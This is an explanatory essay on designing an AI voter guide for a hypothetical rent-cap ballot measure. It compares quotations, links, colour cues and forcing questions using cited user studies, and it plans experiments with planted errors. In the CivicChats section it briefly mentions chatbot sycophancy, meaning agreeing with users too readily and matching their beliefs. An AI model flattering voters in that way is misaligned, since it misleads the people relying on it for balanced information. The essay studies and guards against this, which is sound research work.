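The total narrowly favours a yes vote. If the voter raised the weight on new homes from 2 to 3, the total would be −1 and the recommendation would change. It would also change if the likely effect on new homes were −3 instead of −2, but a dispute over that number is about evidence, not the voter's values. The voter should see both possibilities.

Ordinary software can do this arithmetic, so that the language model cannot bias it. The effect scores are still judgements, and the system should use the same ones for every voter.

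*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) describes a similar feature in a system that selects arguments for poll participants, who can see which arguments the same evidence would have produced under different settings. The paper suggests that people can check a sum of about three terms at most while deciding how to vote. This limit seems sensible, though it is a judgement and has not been measured. It also forces the designers to leave considerations out, which is another reason to let voters add or replace one.

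### The answer

The voter might then see this:

> Based on what you told us, we narrowly suggest voting yes on Proposition R. It limits rent increases to 3% a year in buildings more than 15 years old. "No landlord shall raise the rent of a covered unit by more than three percent" (text of the measure, section 2). Renters in older buildings would be less likely to have to move. In a 2024 state university study of a similar cap, "moves fell by about a fifth." But builders might put up fewer homes. In the same study, "building permits fell by about a tenth." We found no evidence about repairs, so we assumed a small harm. If new homes mattered to you as much as letting renters stay, we would suggest voting no. A larger fall in building would also change the result. The county library runs this guide and has told it not to favour either side. The guide did not use your past conversations. We last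 checked the sources on October 12.

### Links or quoted passages

The answer quotes its sources because most people don't open links. Quoting a source also gives the voter more than offering to find it. Biswas and Lin point out that asking a chatbot for confirmation can send users back to the same system that made the claim.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on quotations. In the study, 162 Americans judged answers that an AI had taken from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had planted errors in about 30% of the answers. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

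The paper reports how often people judged correctly (accuracy) and how often they accepted an answer (acceptance). With 70% of the answers right, these two figures are enough to estimate how people treated right and wrong answers separately:

Right answers accepted = (accuracy + acceptance − 0.3) ÷ 1.4

| Shown with the answer | Average time | Right answers accepted (derived) | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | Trust in the AI (1–7) |
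|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% | 5.4 |

People told right answers from wrong ones about equally well whether they saw the paragraphs or the whole article, but they took 13 seconds less per answer with the paragraphs. Those who saw an explanation were fastest and trusted the AI most, but they accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

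The paragraphs also made people reject more right answers. If the same rates held for a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, people given paragraphs would judge about 84% of its claims correctly, compared with 92% for people given explanations. Someone who accepted every claim would be correct 90% of the time. For this chatbot, paragraphs would be the better choice only if accepting a wrong claim did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

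Another reason for caution is that some of the planted errors were easy to spot, such as moving a Scottish study to Canada. The researchers also excluded responses from people who seemed not to have opened the supporting material, so the results measure the effect of checking only among people who did it. More people could see a short quotation already on the screen, but it would give them less information than three full paragraphs would.

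The whole article was most useful for lists and summaries, which people judged more accurately with it than with an explanation. One sentence from Proposition R can confirm the 3% limit, but confirming what most studies of rent caps found takes more than a single sentence. The system should therefore quote the source for simple facts and link to the full documents for summaries.

*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) offers a way to keep quotations short. Its interface shows the evidence one sentence at a time, starting with the most useful, and readers stop when they have seen enough. Its user study had only five participants, all with a background in computer science, so a team would need to test the interface with voters.

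### Colours, highlights and claim cards

Designers can also attach visual cues to particular claims, and three experiments tested ways to do this.

Xu and colleagues asked 26 creative professionals to develop climate stories with two versions of their chatbot, for 20 minutes each. Both versions had numbered citations. One also had the coloured underlines, and clicking on a quotation opened the source at the right place.

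In the *PaperTrail* study, 26 NASA researchers edited AI-written text about papers on Mars exploration. One interface had ordinary citations. The other split each answer into claims, matched them to evidence, and showed which claims were unsupported and which relevant claims the answer had left out.

In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), 63 students judged AI answers to arithmetic and reading problems. Some saw coloured highlights linking facts in the answer to the same facts in the question.

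| Added feature | Trust (1–7) | Effort spent checking | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured underlines and clickable quotations | 4.58 → 5.11 | Sources opened per person: 1.8 → 2.6 (not significant) | Not measured |
| Claim-by-claim evidence | 4.22 → 3.68 | Clicks per person: 8.3 → 12.5 (not significant) | Not measured |
| Highlighted facts | Not measured | Time per answer: 62 → 47 seconds | 28% → 45% |

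The first two studies used the same trust scale, and trust rose by about half a point in one and fell by about half a point in the other. This may be because about 94% of the quotations the climate writers saw were a reassuring green, while *PaperTrail* drew attention to problems. Neither result shows that people became better at judging answers. The NASA researchers trusted the AI less but edited its text no more than before, and they found the detailed interface harder to use. Many blamed the time limit, and some also complained that the system was slow.

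Xu and colleagues also report a sixfold increase in mouse hovers over citations, from 3.5 to 21.4 per person. But 525 of the 555 hovers were over coloured underlines, which the other version didn't have. Hovers over the numbered citations fell from about 90 to 30. Having more things to hover over could therefore explain much of the increase.

People hovered more over each yellow or red underline than over each green one (3.2 times versus 0.9). That comparison includes only the 18 people who hovered over both kinds, which probably inflates the first figure, but it is still a modest sign that warning colours attract attention.

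Highlights made people judge answers faster and accept both right and wrong ones more often. Acceptance rose from 79% to 84% for right answers, and by about three times as much for wrong ones. Because half of the answers were wrong, the share of correct judgements fell from about 76% to 70%. At the same acceptance rates, highlights would improve decisions only if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time.

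For Proposition R, marking only the claims that failed a check would be safer than colouring the rest green. The system should attach citations to the few claims that could change the recommendation and list its background sources at the end. Citing every claim would make the answer longer, and the *PaperTrail* results suggest that voters might find the longer answer harder to use without becoming more careful.

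### Making people think first

An interface can also ask people to think before they accept the AI's answer. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. In their review of earlier work, Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe such steps as hard to balance, because people get around them if they are too burdensome but don't think differently if they are too light. Compulsory steps can also make users less satisfied.

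The three questions about values are a mild version of this. A stronger version would ask voters how they planned to vote before showing them the arguments. But the CivicChats paper notes that people find it hard to change their minds after making an initial decision. Asking about voting plans is therefore riskier than asking about values, because it could lead voters to defend their first choice.

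Gaikwad and colleagues propose asking readers to confirm a key provision before they draft a change to a bill. The rent guide could show the question "Does the cap cover your building?" beside the relevant sentence from the source. This would take renters a few seconds and give them a reason to read the source.

### Open or hidden reasoning, advice or comparison

The answer's line about what would change the recommendation contains the reasoning that matters most to the voter. The table of weights can stay behind a button, since many voters won't want it. A longer reasoning trace may not exist. AI-Voyager, for example, runs its models with reasoning turned off.

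Designers also have to decide whether the system should recommend how to vote. Civic Sage excludes all opinions, arguments and persuasive content. This protects its neutrality, but it means voters don't see the arguments for and against Proposition R, which many would find useful.

A guide could also present the comparison without asking about the voter's values: "Vote yes if keeping renters in their homes matters most to you, and no if you care more about new homes." This is shorter and makes flattery less likely, because the system has no information about the voter. But it leaves the voter to weigh the priorities, and someone with mixed priorities may not know which half applies.

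This comparison is probably the better default, and voters who ask for a recommendation and answer the questions can still get one. A headline of "yes" can easily hide how close the result was, even if it reads "narrow yes".

### CivicChats

CivicChats combines several of these choices in one tool. Researchers at the University of Chicago and the Australian National University built it, and in *CivicChats* they describe its three modes:

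- a question-and-answer mode, which explains the measure without favouring a side
- an argumentative mode, which presents strong arguments against the user's position
- a reflective mode, which asks what values lie behind the user's position and what would change it

The researchers worry that mainstream chatbots match users' beliefs and move too quickly to a tidy answer. The argumentative mode should help, but its content still depends on what the user thinks. It would give a supporter of Proposition R the case against it and an opponent the case for it. If both already had good reasons for their views, the arguments could leave them less sure without making them better informed.

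The team tests the tool in two stages. In the first, a separate language model scores whole conversations against checklists. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* says the checklists cover even-handedness, suitable challenges to the user, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user too readily. In the second stage, a study compares voters who use the three modes with voters who don't use a chatbot. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their plans in advance, and it was still under way when the university described it.

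The study tests whether voters understand the ballot measure and its trade-offs, how confident they are in their decision, and how well they justify it, then repeats the tests a month later. This is a good plan because it doesn't assume that a chatbot with good checklist scores helps voters, and because the follow-up can detect benefits that fade, as BallotBot's did within a week.

The published plan doesn't mention planted errors, so the study may not show whether voters notice when CivicChats is wrong.

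### How to test a design

Before recruiting participants, a team building the rent guide should test the software. The team should check a sample of the claims the system marked as supported, as well as those it flagged. It should also ask about Proposition R many times, varying the user's stated values and party, and count how often the factual part of the answer changes.

The next stage is an experiment with voters. The team could randomly assign each voter to see an answer alone, with links or with quotations. Each version should contain the same right and wrong claims, including several kinds of error.

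| Planted fault | Example | How a voter could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The answer says 5%, but the measure says 3% | Read the quotation |
| Missing exception | The answer says the cap covers every building | Read further in the measure |
| Wrong conclusion from a real quotation | The answer blames a cap for a fall in building permits, but nearby cities had the same fall | Open the study |
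| Missing argument | The answer leaves out new homes | Search elsewhere |

Quotations would probably help most with the first fault. A design that handles only that fault well could still give voters a misleading account of the measure.

The team should record whether people accept each claim and report the results separately for right and wrong claims. It can then estimate how often people would decide correctly at the guide's real error rate. It should also log which sources people open, how long they keep them open, and whether they search elsewhere, but it shouldn't count mouse hovers as checking.

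To compare parties fairly, half of the wrong claims should favour Proposition R and half should count against it. The team can then see whether Democrats and Republicans each accept more of the wrong claims that suit their side, and whether quotations reduce that tendency. The team should also ask people beforehand what they think of rent caps, since some will disagree with their party.

These comparisons need a large sample. Suppose people shown links accept 60% of wrong claims, and the team hopes that quotations will cut this to 50%. The team would need about 385 independent judgements of wrong claims for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each person judges four wrong claims, and judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the team would need about 154 people per design, or 308 in total.

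Testing whether the benefit is ten points larger for one party than for the other takes about four times as many people, or roughly 1,230. A later follow-up requires recruiting even more, because some participants will drop out. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), where Republicans and Democrats practised political arguments, 350 of 527 participants completed a second session. With the same dropout rate, the team would have to recruit about 1,850 people.

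Participants shouldn't know in advance that the study is about errors, because they would check more than usual. The team must therefore correct every planted claim before participants leave. An invented measure like Proposition R would also be safer than one on the current ballot, since some people may remember the false claim and forget the correction.
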